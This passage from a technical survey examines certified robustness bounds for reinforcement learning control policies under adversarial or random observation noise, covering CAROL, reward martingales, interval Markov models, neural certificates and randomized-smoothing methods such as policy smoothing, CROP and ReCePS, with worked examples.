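Yang and colleagues certified each policy from 25 starting states, with a perturbation radius of 1/255, or about 0.004. They trained the policies with radii of 0.05 for Walker2d and Ant and 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, which are 13 and 19 times larger. They chose the smaller radius because tight bounds over many steps are hard to compute. To compare different horizons, they divided each certified total reward by the number of steps.

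CAROL's policies had better certified rewards than those of MBPO, its base algorithm, when each was verified with the model from its own training. A second comparison added SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, two methods that train policies to withstand observation errors, considering each decision separately. Yang and colleagues verified every policy against the same five models, trained separately on data from random policies, so that no method benefited from a more accurate model. CAROL again had the best certified rewards, though they were slightly lower than with its own model. For some combinations of policy and model, the verifier returned no finite bound.

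The bounds weakened quickly as the horizon grew. CAROL no longer gave a good bound for Ant at 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20. For HalfCheetah, 20 steps is one second of a 50-second episode. The useful certificates for these two robots cover at most about 2% of an episode, although the theorem allows any horizon and Yang and colleagues call CAROL the first framework to guarantee robustness at the level of whole episodes.

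Most of this decline must come from the accumulating effect of the attack or from loose enclosures, not from model error. When Yang and colleagues set the allowance for model error to zero, the certified rewards rose but generally followed the same pattern, although Walker2d then had reasonable bounds over longer horizons.

They also compared certified totals with returns under the MAD attack from the same starts. The certified total was always lower, as it should be, and the gap widened with the horizon. They suggest that the attack may be too weak to find the true worst case, or that errors in the analysis may accumulate. For Ant, accumulated errors seem more likely to account for most of the gap. The same method's policies lost only 6% of their average return over full episodes under MAD at a radius 13 times larger. MAD can be far weaker than a learned attacker, as the earlier results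 on Ant showed, but a collapse within ten steps at a radius of 0.004 would still be surprising.

### Why the averages are not comparable

The paper also reports ordinary averages for CAROL over 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps:

| Robot | Average return, no attack | Average return under MAD, training radius |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,290 | 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 3,784 | 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,822 | 3,962 |
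| Ant | 5,697 | 5,362 |

These results show that the training works against this attack. MBPO's average reward on Ant fell from 4,052 to 406 under MAD. However, SA-PPO did better than CAROL on Walker2d, with and without the attack.

The certificate covers only the first few steps of an episode, which may not be typical, so Ant's certified reward per step isn't directly comparable with its average of 5.7 points per step over a full episode (5,697 divided by 1,000). HalfCheetah, for example, starts almost at rest and earns most of its reward from speed, so its first ten steps would earn less than average even without an attack. Multiplying a certified reward per step by 1,000 wouldn't give a guaranteed reward for the full episode either, because the proof doesn't cover the steps after the horizon, when the robot could fall or run backwards.

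The averages also come from the real simulator, with a radius of either zero or the training value, while the certified figures come from the learned model with a radius of 1/255. A fair comparison would run the policy in the simulator from the same 25 starts, for the same number of steps and at the same radius, once undisturbed and once under a strong attack. The comparison with MAD is close to this but covers only a few example starts. So the gap between the proved reward and the average reward for a full episode on these robots is unknown.

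### A statistical bound or none at all

Wendl and colleagues object that learned models yield only an empirical or probabilistic bound on the worst-case return, whereas their own method gives a proven bound. The objection is correct, and the missing value of $C$ strengthens it. Without that value, the certified figures are not even a complete probabilistic bound for the simulator.

In CAROL's defense, the verification tools have no sound model of MuJoCo, so the stronger kind of proof doesn't exist for these robots. The Munich group itself had to rely on attacks for Hopper, and attacks don't prove a lower bound. CAROL's figure at least covers every observation error within the radius, including those no attack has found, but only for a learned model of the simulator.

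The certified figures are best understood as verified bounds for the learned model, and as evidence about the simulator only to the extent that the model is accurate. Running attacked episodes in the simulator from many new starts, and counting how often the return falls below the certified total for that start, would strengthen that evidence. Any such case would show that model error had made the bound invalid for the simulator.

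Learned models also have one advantage over equations because they can use measurements from the robot itself. The error allowance then covers the difference between the model and reality, rather than between the model and another simulator.

### Error bounds for whole trajectories

Later work has mainly improved the treatment of model error. In 2024, Wu and colleagues still assumed that their neural network models were exact. More recent methods use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that measures a model's errors on a calibration set and uses a high percentile of those errors as the error margin for new cases. The technique needs no assumptions about the model, but the new cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

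*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) applies this to entire trajectories. Errors accumulate when a one-step model runs repeatedly on its own predictions, so the paper trains several small networks, each of which predicts one segment of the trajectory directly from the start state. It then encloses the networks' outputs and widens the enclosure by the conformal margin. It tests the method on a quadcopter with 12 state variables and a powertrain with 27.

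Their margin can also allow for a difference between simulation and reality, but users must justify a bound on that difference. Suppose the aim is to cover 95% of real trajectories, and the distribution of prediction errors in reality differs from the simulated one by at most 3 percentage points in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). The method then uses a margin that covers slightly more than 98% of simulated trajectories.

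*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to CAROL's setting. It trains a policy and a model together, and its seven test environments include HalfCheetah and a 72-dimensional car navigation task. It calibrates the margin on 1,000 trajectories so that 90% of new trajectories stay within it at every step. CAROL's allowance covers 90% of single predictions, which under CAROL's own assumptions means only 35% of ten-step trajectories.

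They then check 2,000 new starts and count those for which the predicted trajectory, with its margin, avoids every unsafe state. If a share $v$ of the $N$ starts passes, their theorem gives

$$\text{probability of staying safe} \;\ge\; \left(v - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where $\alpha = 0.1$ is the share of trajectories allowed outside the margin and $\delta = 0.05$. Each start either passes or fails, so the sampling term needs no unknown variance, unlike CAROL's. With 2,000 starts it is 0.03, and even if every start passes, the guaranteed probability is only 83%. An unlimited number of starts would raise it to 85.5%. As in CAROL, more starts can't remove the deduction for model error, but here it is a known number that doesn't grow with the horizon. The margin usually does grow, which makes the safety check harder to pass. The theorem also assumes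 that the 90% coverage holds for each individual start, while standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starts.

On CartPole, this method guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the five existing methods compared with it had a useful guarantee beyond 20. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled episodes to certify, with a stated risk and confidence, that a racing drone reaches its target safely.

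None of these three later methods bounds a return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses reward under observation attacks, for objectives that give extra weight to bad outcomes, but it belongs to a separate line of work that adds random noise to the policy's inputs. The margins of Ma and colleagues could probably support a return bound. If the reward function is known, adding up the lowest reward within the margin at each step gives a total that at least 90% of trajectories should reach. Their margins don't cover observation errors, though, so a bound against CAROL's adversary would also have to enclose every observation the policy might receive.

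## Bounds on expected reward for systems with random noise

The Munich group and Yang and colleagues both assumed an adversary who chooses the worst observation errors. Many real disturbances are random instead, so the worst possible run may be too unlikely for a bound on it to be useful. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example. A robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 units forward with probability 3/4 or slips 0.01 units back with probability 1/4, and it stops once it is within 1 unit of the target.

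If each step gives a reward of -1, the robot's return has no lower bound, because the robot could keep slipping forever. But its expected return is -1,800. The robot has 9 units to cover and advances 0.005 units per step on average, so it needs 1,800 steps on average.

In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (2023; AAAI 2024), Zhi, Wang and colleagues prove bounds on the expected reward of neural network policies with random observation errors. They also aim to bound the probability of an unusually low return.

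### Martingales and expected return

A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's money in a fair game is the standard example. A submartingale never falls on average from one step to the next, and a supermartingale never rises on average.

Let $h(s)$ be a guess at the return still to come from state $s$. Zhi and colleagues call $h$ a lower reward submartingale if it meets two conditions, where $r$ is the reward for the next step and $s'$ is the next state:

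$$\mathbb{E}[\,r + h(s')\,] \ge h(s) \quad \text{in every non-terminal state},$$

$$K \le h(s) \le K' \quad \text{in every terminal state}.$$

An upper reward supermartingale has $\le$ instead of $\ge$ in the first condition.

To see why this bounds the return, add the rewards collected so far to the guess for the rest:

$$Y_n = r_1 + \dots + r_n + h(s_n).$$

The first condition means that $Y$, which starts at $h(s_0)$, never falls on average. When the episode ends, $Y$ equals the return plus the terminal value of $h$, which is at most $K'$. So for every start state $s_0$, the expected return is at least $h(s_0) - K'$. By the same argument, an upper reward supermartingale shows that the expected return is at most $h(s_0) - K$.

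For the robot at distance $x$, one possible choice is $h(x) = -220(x-1)$, which corresponds to a loss of 220 points per unit of distance. The robot loses 1 point per step but moves 0.005 units closer on average, which raises $h$ by 1.1. So $Y$ rises by 0.1 per step on average, and the expected return from a distance of 10 is at least $-220 \times 9 = -1{,}980$. With 180 in place of 220, $Y$ falls by 0.1 per step on average, which gives an upper bound of -1,620. With 200, both conditions hold with equality and both bounds are exactly -1,800. The expected return itself is always a valid choice of $h$, so there is always a choice that makes both bounds exact.

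The argument also works only if the episode ends. Suppose a machine runs forever and earns nothing. Let $h$ be 0 in a terminal state that the machine never reaches and 5 everywhere else. The first condition holds, since $0 + 5 \ge 5$, but the resulting bound of 5 is false. Zhi and colleagues therefore require a finite expected number of steps and a limit on how much $h$ can change in one step. The optional stopping theorem, a standard result about martingales, then justifies comparing $Y$ at the start with $Y$ at the end. To prove termination, they use a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function that falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average. The robot's distance is one example.

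### The chance of a low return

Nearly half of the robot's episodes return less than -1,800. To bound the chance of a much lower return, Zhi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. If $Y$ never falls on average and each change lies in a range of width $w$, the probability that $Y$ is at least $\lambda$ below its starting value after $n$ steps is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\lambda^2}{n\,w^2}\right).$$

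With $h(x) = -200(x-1)$, the robot's $Y$ rises by 1 on a forward step and falls by 3 on a slip, so $w = 4$. If the return is below -1,980, the robot has not arrived after 1,980 steps, and $Y$ is then at least 180 below its starting value. The formula gives a probability of at most 13% for such a return. The true probability is about 1%, so the bound is valid but loose.

The proof in the preprint leaves out $n$ and treats a whole episode as a single step. For the robot, that would give a bound of $e^{-4050}$, which is false. A theorem of the same form is correct, but its constants are much weaker for long episodes. Zhi and colleagues report that their tail bounds closely enclose the frequencies in simulation, but that agreement doesn't supply the factor missing from the proof.

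### Training the function and checking every state

Zhi and colleagues represent $h$ as a neural network with three layers of 200 ReLU units and train it on a grid of states. The loss penalizes terminal values outside [-0.01, 0.01] and grid points where the first condition fails. During training, the program estimates the expectation by averaging $h$ over sampled next states. The loss also penalizes a lower bound that is more than 0.1 below the worst return in 200 simulated episodes.

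A separate check then has to cover the states between the grid points. Like the theorem of Yang and colleagues, it uses Lipschitz constants: $L_h$ for $h$, $L_f$ for the physics and $L_\pi$ for the policy. If every state is within $\tau$ of a grid point, the condition holds everywhere as long as it holds at each grid point with a margin of

$$\tau\,L_h\,\bigl(1 + L_f(1+L_\pi)\bigr).$$

The leading 1 accounts for the change in $h$ at the current state, and the rest for the change at the next state, which depends on the current state both directly and through the action.

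The robot always pushes forward, so $L_\pi = 0$ and $L_f = 1$, and the margin is $2\tau L_h$. Anyone can see that the condition holds everywhere for a linear $h$, but a program that relied only on the grid would need this many points:

| Loss per unit assumed by $h$ | Proved bound on the expected return | Average rise in $Y$ per step | Grid points per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | -2,700 | 0.5 | 600 |
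| 220 | -1,980 | 0.1 | 2,200 |
| 202 | -1,818 | 0.01 | 20,200 |
| 200 | -1,800 | 0 | No grid is fine enough |

A tighter bound requires a smaller margin, and therefore a finer grid. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

If the check fails at some points, the program adds them to the training data, makes the grid finer and trains again. It stops when a function passes or after 60 minutes.

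The check also needs a guaranteed bound on the expectation, since an average over samples could be wrong. The program divides the range of the noise into cells and uses interval analysis to find the lowest value of $h$ that each cell can lead to. It must then weight each value by the probability of its cell. The formula in the preprint uses the cell's volume instead, which is generally incorrect. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) uses probabilities as the weights in the corresponding upper bound.

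Some of the policies take one action throughout each region of the state space. For these, Zhi and colleagues compute the exact probability that a noisy observation falls in each region, so the expectation is a finite sum.

### What the check assumes

The user has to know the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise. The states must stay within a bounded set, so the robot would need a wall somewhere behind it. Zhi and colleagues allow random errors only in the observations and leave random dynamics to future work, although the same argument about $Y$ would apply to them.

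They also assume that the policy is Lipschitz continuous. A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" is not, because its action jumps at the boundary between them. This affects the tested CartPole and mountain car policies, which have discrete actions, and all the policies with one action per region. The approach probably still works, because the noise makes the probability of each action change gradually with the true state. But a valid margin would then have to be derived from the noise distribution, whereas the printed one is derived from $L_\pi$.

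The check is also limited because it replaces the reward at every step with the lowest reward possible anywhere, so the proved lower bound can't exceed that reward times the expected number of steps. This doesn't loosen the bound in CartPole, where the reward is always 1 per step, or in the discrete version of mountain car, where it is always -1. But suppose the robot's reward were -3 per step between distances 7 and 3, and -1 elsewhere. The expected return would be -3,400, while the best provable bound would be -5,400. Using the lowest reward near each grid point would remove most of this gap.

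### Results on four tasks

Zhi and colleagues ran experiments on CartPole, mountain car, and two benchmarks with two state variables each, called B1 and B2. They added either Gaussian or uniform noise to every observed quantity. The noise was large. In CartPole, for example, the uniform errors went up to 0.2, while the limit on the pole's tilt is 0.21 radians (12 degrees).

These are the total times for training and checking a lower bound:

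| Task | Noise | Ordinary policy | Policy with one action per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 2,302 s | 1,987 s |
| CartPole | Uniform, up to 0.2 | 1,658 s | 1,616 s |
| B1 | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.3 | 1,036 s | 670 s |
| B1 | Uniform, up to 0.5 | 1,225 s | 856 s |

Upper bounds took somewhat less time, between 546 and 2,076 seconds. Starting with a coarse grid made the process slower overall. For an upper bound on mountain car, an initial $\tau$ of 0.014 led to three rounds of training and took 3,484 seconds, while 0.01 needed one round and 1,240 seconds. CartPole, B1 and B2 all ran out of time when $\tau$ started at 0.04.

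Zhi and colleagues present the certified intervals only in charts, which show the lower and upper bounds around the average return of 200 simulated episodes for each start state. They describe the fit as tight. In mountain car, more noise lowered the average return but had no clear effect on the width of the interval.

The bounds can be this close to the simulated averages because both describe an expected return. They differ only because of looseness in the proof and sampling error in the simulations. A worst-case bound would also differ from the average by the gap between an average episode and the worst one.

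The training target also tightens the bounds by raising the lower bound to roughly the worst simulated return. The intervals were visibly wider without it. Using simulated returns this way doesn't make the result circular, because the check has to succeed whatever the target is. But the penalty vanishes once the lower bound reaches the target, so the loss doesn't push the bound further toward the average return.

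The bounds for B1 and B2 are surprisingly tight if the reward varies much between states, because the check uses the lowest reward. Either the reward is nearly constant in those tasks, or the software uses a finer calculation than the printed formula.

### Finite models with ranges of probabilities

Another approach replaces the continuous system with a finite one. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) applies it to policies that choose their actions at random in an otherwise deterministic environment. The method groups similar states and uses an optimization solver to bound the probability of each action within a group. It also computes a set containing every state that each action can lead to. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities. Working backward from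 the last step and taking the worst probabilities in each range gives an upper bound on the chance of failure within $k$ steps.

Suppose a policy takes a risky action with probability between 0.2 and 0.3 in every state of a group, and fails after taking it three times in a row. The model gives a failure probability of at most $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ over three steps. From states where the probability of the action stays at 0.2, the true failure probability is 0.8%. Splitting the group narrows the range of action probabilities within each part, so Bacci and Parker's program repeatedly splits the groups with the most uncertainty.

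The model contains no rewards. In CartPole, though, each safe step earns one point, so an upper bound on the probability of failure also gives a lower bound on the expected reward. If the probability of failing within 20 steps is at most 2%, the expected return over those steps is at least $0.98 \times 20 = 19.6$. For other tasks, one could assign each group of states the lowest reward of any state in it, and the same backward calculation would give a lower bound on the expected return.

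The finite model also does not require a Lipschitz constant, so the policy can have jumps. However, the number of groups can grow rapidly with the horizon, whereas a martingale condition covers a single step and holds for episodes of any length.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removes the limit on the number of steps for systems whose state variables are bounded integers. The method groups states by linear conditions and adds new conditions when a supposed failure is impossible in the real system. Their program derived upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure, while standard probabilistic verification programs solved almost none of the same problems.

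### Newer neural certificates

Most later work on neural martingales bounds the probability of an event instead of the return. Badings and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $\rho$, a system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. They start from a non-negative function that is at most 1 at every start and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in every unsafe state, and that falls on average at each step before the goal. Such a function rises from 1 to $1/(1-\rho)$ with probability at most $1-\rho$.

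For $\rho = 99.9999\%$, the certificate has to rise from 1 to a million between the initial states and the unsafe states, so its Lipschitz constant is huge and the grid has to be extremely fine. Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants and refine the grid only around points where refinement could help. With these changes they verified policies at 99.9999%. They also use the certificate's lowest and highest values in each cell, which would probably tighten reward martingales too.

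*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver instead of a grid to check the certificate over every state. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) extends the method to systems that change continuously over time under noise. For such systems, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) scales to at least ten dimensions, though its guarantees at that size are statistical.

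All of these methods assume fixed physical parameters. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, handle unknown parameters by adding them to the state as variables that never change, so a single certificate covers every value in a range. So far they have tested this on random walks with polynomial equations, and their certificates bound probabilities rather than expected reward. The same approach should work for a reward martingale, with an unknown mass as one more input to $h$, but it would add a dimension to the grid.

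### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces estimates of expected return, such as the critic in the Munich work, which approximates the value function. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, the exact value function of a policy gives a certificate that the policy meets a specification with probability 1. The specification can be any property in linear temporal logic, such as "reach this region and stay there".

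In their example, the state starts at 100 and follows $x' = 0.5x + \text{noise}$, with noise between -0.1 and 0.1. It must settle between -1 and 1 without ever falling below -1. The reward is 0 before the state settles and 1 at every step after. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, a settled state has the value $C = 1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. A state $k$ steps from settling has the value $100\,\gamma^k$, so the certificate, $C$ minus the value, is $100(1 - \gamma^k)$. The certificate is 6.79 at the start, seven steps from settling, then 5.85 one step later, and it falls to 0 when the state settles.

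The theorem guarantees that the certificate exists if the policy satisfies the specification and the expected time to reach the rewarded states is bounded. Someone with a policy of unknown quality still has to compute the value function and check the conditions in every state.

The experiments use a maze of 20 by 20 cells, small enough to compute values exactly. For each of eight specifications, the certificate was valid for a policy that met the specification and invalid for one that didn't. Abate, Contro and colleagues leave neural networks and continuous states to future work.

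The certificate proves the temporal property but doesn't bound the return of the original task. For reward martingales, the exact undiscounted value function satisfies both the upper and the lower condition with equality, so a trained critic, adjusted to leave room for the margin, would be a natural first guess for $h$. Because a critic is only approximate, it would still have to pass the full check.

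### When the noise differs from the model

A bound on expected return depends on the assumed probabilities. In the full version of the robot example, a hill between distances 7 and 3 makes slipping more likely. If the slip probability rises gradually from 25% to 35% at the steepest point and then drops back, the expected return falls from -1,800 to about -2,020. This is below the lower bound of -1,980 proved for flat ground.

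Giacobbe and colleagues developed a monitor that checks for such violations while the system runs. It places imaginary bets against the certificate. In the robot example, each slip scores 3/4 and each forward step scores -1/4. At the assumed slip rate of 25%, the average score is zero, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, the probability of an alarm is at most 1/20, however long the robot runs.

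If the monitor stakes half its wealth on every step, a slip multiplies its wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. On flat ground the same strategy slowly loses money, so Giacobbe and colleagues let the monitor open new accounts during the run and give more weight to recent or nearby observations.

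If the reward depends only on the state, their conditions also cover a lower reward submartingale. The certificate is then $-h$, and the reward is the most that $-h$ may rise on average per step. The monitor could therefore test a proved reward bound on a deployed robot, but it checks only the states that the robot visits, so a run without an alarm doesn't confirm the bound for other starting states.

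## Policies with noise added to their inputs

Deliberately adding random noise to a policy's inputs limits what an adversary can achieve. If every observation already contains a random error, a small extra shift by the adversary barely changes the distribution of what the policy receives, and so barely changes the distribution of returns. This technique, called randomized smoothing, comes from image classification. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses it to prove lower bounds on expected return. The method only requires running episodes and recording the returns, so the simulator can be a black box, and neither sound enclosures nor a learned model like CAROL's is needed.

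### The bound for one threshold

At each step, the controller adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observed quantity before the policy receives it. The adversary adds a shift $\epsilon_t$ as well. A budget $B$ limits the total size of the shifts over the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\|\epsilon_1\|^2 + \|\epsilon_2\|^2 + \dots} \;\le\; B.$$

The adversary can use the whole budget on one critical step or spread it over several steps. It may know the policy and everything that has happened so far, including the earlier noise, but not the noise that the controller is about to add.

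Consider first a single step with one observed number. Without an attack, the total error $x$ is normally distributed around 0. With an attack, its distribution is centred on $B$. The ratio of the second density to the first is

$$\exp\left(\frac{2xB - B^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which rises with $x$. The attack therefore makes low values of $x$ less likely and high values more likely.

Suppose that the return reaches some threshold with probability $p$ when there is no attack. The attack does the most harm if the policy succeeds exactly when $x$ is low, that is, below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the shift, $x$ stays below that value with probability

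$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

In every other case the probability of success is at least this high. This argument applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics.

Longer episodes complicate the proof because the adversary can infer something about the earlier noise from the policy's actions and choose its next shift accordingly. The combined errors then no longer follow a normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that this adaptation doesn't lower the bound. In the worst case, no strategy does more harm than using the whole budget on one coordinate at the first step. The noise has the same spread in every direction, so only the total length of the shift matters. The formula therefore holds for an entire episode.

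For example, if a policy succeeds in 90% of its noisy episodes and $\sigma = 0.2$, the guaranteed success rates are:

| Budget $B$ | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 78.3% |
| 0.2 | 61.1% |
| 0.4 | 23.6% |

Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which an adversary reduces the success rate to exactly this value, so no method can give a better bound from $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$ alone. But the true worst case for a particular policy and task may be much better than this bound.

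### From thresholds to the mean return

If returns are never negative, the mean return is the area under the curve of $P(\text{return} \ge x)$ over all thresholds $x$. Applying the formula at each threshold therefore gives a lower bound on the mean. Suppose a game lasts up to 200 steps, with one point per step, and the budget equals $\sigma$:

| Threshold | Reached without an attack | Guaranteed under attack | Points since the previous threshold |
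|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 90.8% | 50 |
| 100 | 95% | 74.1% | 50 |
| 200 | 80% | 43.7% | 100 |

Multiplying each probability by the points in its row and adding the results gives a mean of at least 177 without an attack and at least 126 with one. Using more thresholds makes both figures more accurate.

The calculation becomes very simple when the noisy policy's returns are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The bound on the mean is then

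$$m - s\,\frac{B}{\sigma}.$$

When the small system from the first section starts at exactly 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ gives a return with a mean of -1.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. With a budget of 0.2, the bound is about -1.93. An adversary can lower the return almost exactly to this bound because the return is nearly linear in the errors.

### What the episodes can establish

The proof covers every possible attack within the budget. Kumar and colleagues estimate the distribution of returns without an attack from 10,000 noisy episodes per task, so they state their bounds with 95% confidence. The bounds apply to the expected return over the benchmark's random starts.

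The number of episodes matters a great deal for large budgets, because the formula magnifies the small failure rate that even a perfect record can't rule out. These are the highest success rates that a perfect record can guarantee with 95% confidence:

| Episodes, all successful | $B = \sigma$ | $B = 2\sigma$ | $B = 4\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.3% | 45.5% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% | 92.4% | 28.5% |
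| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 70.1% |

Kumar and colleagues needed up to 0.46 seconds to run a one-round game of Pong with noisy inputs on one graphics card. At that speed, 10,000 games take 77 minutes, and a million take more than five days.

Bounds at many thresholds need a larger margin, since all the estimated probabilities must be right at once. With 10,000 episodes, the standard method subtracts 1.4 percentage points from each probability. If every episode succeeds, this lowers the guaranteed success rate at $B = 2\sigma$ from 92% to 58%.

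### A small error at every step uses up the budget

Most methods in the earlier sections limit the error in each observed quantity at each step. To shift $d$ quantities by $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, an adversary needs a total budget of $\epsilon\sqrt{dT}$. For CAROL's radius of 1/255, the cheetah's 17 observations and a full episode of 1,000 steps, that comes to 0.51. If the noise has $\sigma = 0.25$, this is about $2\sigma$, and a useful guarantee is still possible, provided the cheetah can run with that much noise. CAROL's useful certificates for the cheetah ended before step 20.

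Guarantees are much harder to obtain for images. Kumar and colleagues used frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so an error of 0.05 in every pixel gives a single frame a total error of 4.2 in Euclidean norm. Even with $\sigma = 1$, twenty times the error in each pixel, tolerating this error in one frame would require a budget of more than $4\sigma$.

The method can also fail on long games. Kumar and colleagues got useful bounds for Pong when the game ended after one goal, but not for the full game, which a player wins by scoring 21. The formula covers games in which one early shift ruins every later reward. In Pong, the rounds are nearly independent, so an adversary would have to attack each of them. Attacking 21 rounds equally takes $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6, times the budget for one round. Offsetting that larger budget would take 4.6 times as much noise, which the policy can't tolerate.

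### CROP: mean, percentile and absolute bounds

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives three kinds of bound for policies with discrete actions. It limits the error at each step to $\epsilon$, so the total error over $H$ steps is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$.

The first bound concerns the mean. It relies on the fact that noise makes the mean return a smooth function of the adversary's shifts, with a known Lipschitz constant. If $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns, the mean falls by at most

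$$\frac{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\sqrt{H}.$$

This bound is valid but loose. For the policy with a 90% success rate and a total shift of $\sigma$, it guarantees a success rate of only 10.2%, compared with 61.1% from policy smoothing. The constant is twice as large as necessary, because the formula of Kumar and colleagues never falls faster than half this rate. Halving the constant raises the guarantee to 50.1%.

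The second bound concerns a percentile of the return. Under attack, the $p$-th percentile is at least as high as the $p'$-th percentile without an attack, where

$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the total shift is $\sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 15.9th percentile of returns without an attack. By the same formula, all but 5% of attacked episodes have returns at or above the 0.41st percentile of returns without an attack. In a sample of 10,000 returns, this is roughly the 41st lowest, minus a margin for sampling error.

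Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReCePS* that CROP's proofs assume an adversary who doesn't react during the episode. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues removes this limitation for the percentile bound, because it covers reacting adversaries with the same total budget.

The third bound covers every attacked episode from one start, but it applies to policies that add noise to their inputs. The controller makes many noisy copies of each observation, averages the network's value estimates for each action over the copies, and takes the action with the highest average. If that average is well above the runner-up's, small shifts in the observation can't change the choice. For example, if the two averages are 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$, no shift smaller than 0.059 changes the action.

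Where the gap is too small, a program follows every action that the adversary could cause. The lowest return on any branch of the resulting tree is the bound. This works only if the environment is deterministic, and the tree can grow quickly. For example, 20 steps with two possible actions each give about a million branches. The program therefore discards branches that can't lower the bound and reuses earlier results. The averages still come from samples, so even this "absolute" bound holds only with a stated confidence.

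The tree search gave the tightest results. Over a wide range of error sizes, the returns under attack equaled the bound, so the worst case in those tests was known exactly. On Pong, though, the search gave bounds above zero only for small errors and little added noise.

### ReCePS: an optimization over possible distributions

Mu and colleagues start from the distribution of episodes without an attack. They consider every distribution within a set distance of it, which is large enough to include all those an adversary could produce. The bound is the lowest mean return among these distributions. Although the set is infinite, finding this minimum reduces to a convex optimization problem with two unknowns. They solve the problem with 1,000 episodes, then use 10,000 new ones to compute a bound that holds with 99% confidence. Because the second sample is new, a poor solution from the first makes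 the bound lower but not invalid.

The choice of distance determines which attacks the bound covers. Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, which has an adjustable parameter, for the total budget $B$ used so far, and total variation for attacks with a limit on the sum of the absolute errors. Two normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $B$ apart have a total variation distance of $2\Phi(B/2\sigma) - 1$, which is 0.383 when $B = \sigma$.

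The methods compare as follows for a 90% success rate, a total shift of $\sigma$ and no sampling error:

| Method | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | 61.1% |
| CROP, mean bound | 10.2% |
| ReCePS, hockey-stick divergence with the best parameter | 61.1% |
| ReCePS, total variation | 51.7% |

If the absolute errors add up to at most $B$, their total size as defined earlier is also at most $B$. The 61.1% from policy smoothing therefore already applies, and the total variation bound is unnecessary here.

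Mu and colleagues argue that their bound is always at least as tight as the one from policy smoothing, but this can't be right for normally distributed noise. If the distribution of returns is known exactly, policy smoothing gives the best possible bound on the mean, because one can construct a game with that distribution in which an adversary reaches the bound at every threshold at once. In their experiments, their bound was tighter as the budget grew, especially on Freeway, a game about crossing a road. This is probably because the two methods handle sampling error differently, and that error can be large, as the drop from 92% to 58% showed.

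The optimization also needs the lowest return that can occur. Using the lowest return in the sample instead could make the bound too high.

A more useful extension covers attacks on actions. The policy occasionally takes an action other than its preferred one, and the adversary can change a limited number of actions. Suppose a policy has two actions and takes the less preferred one with probability 0.1. Forcing one action can make any outcome at most ten times as likely, so a failure rate of 1% rises to at most 10%. With two forced actions, the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee. Mu and colleagues used the Rényi divergence to bound the effect of such attacks and tested their bound on CartPole.

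### Guarantees and attacks in the experiments

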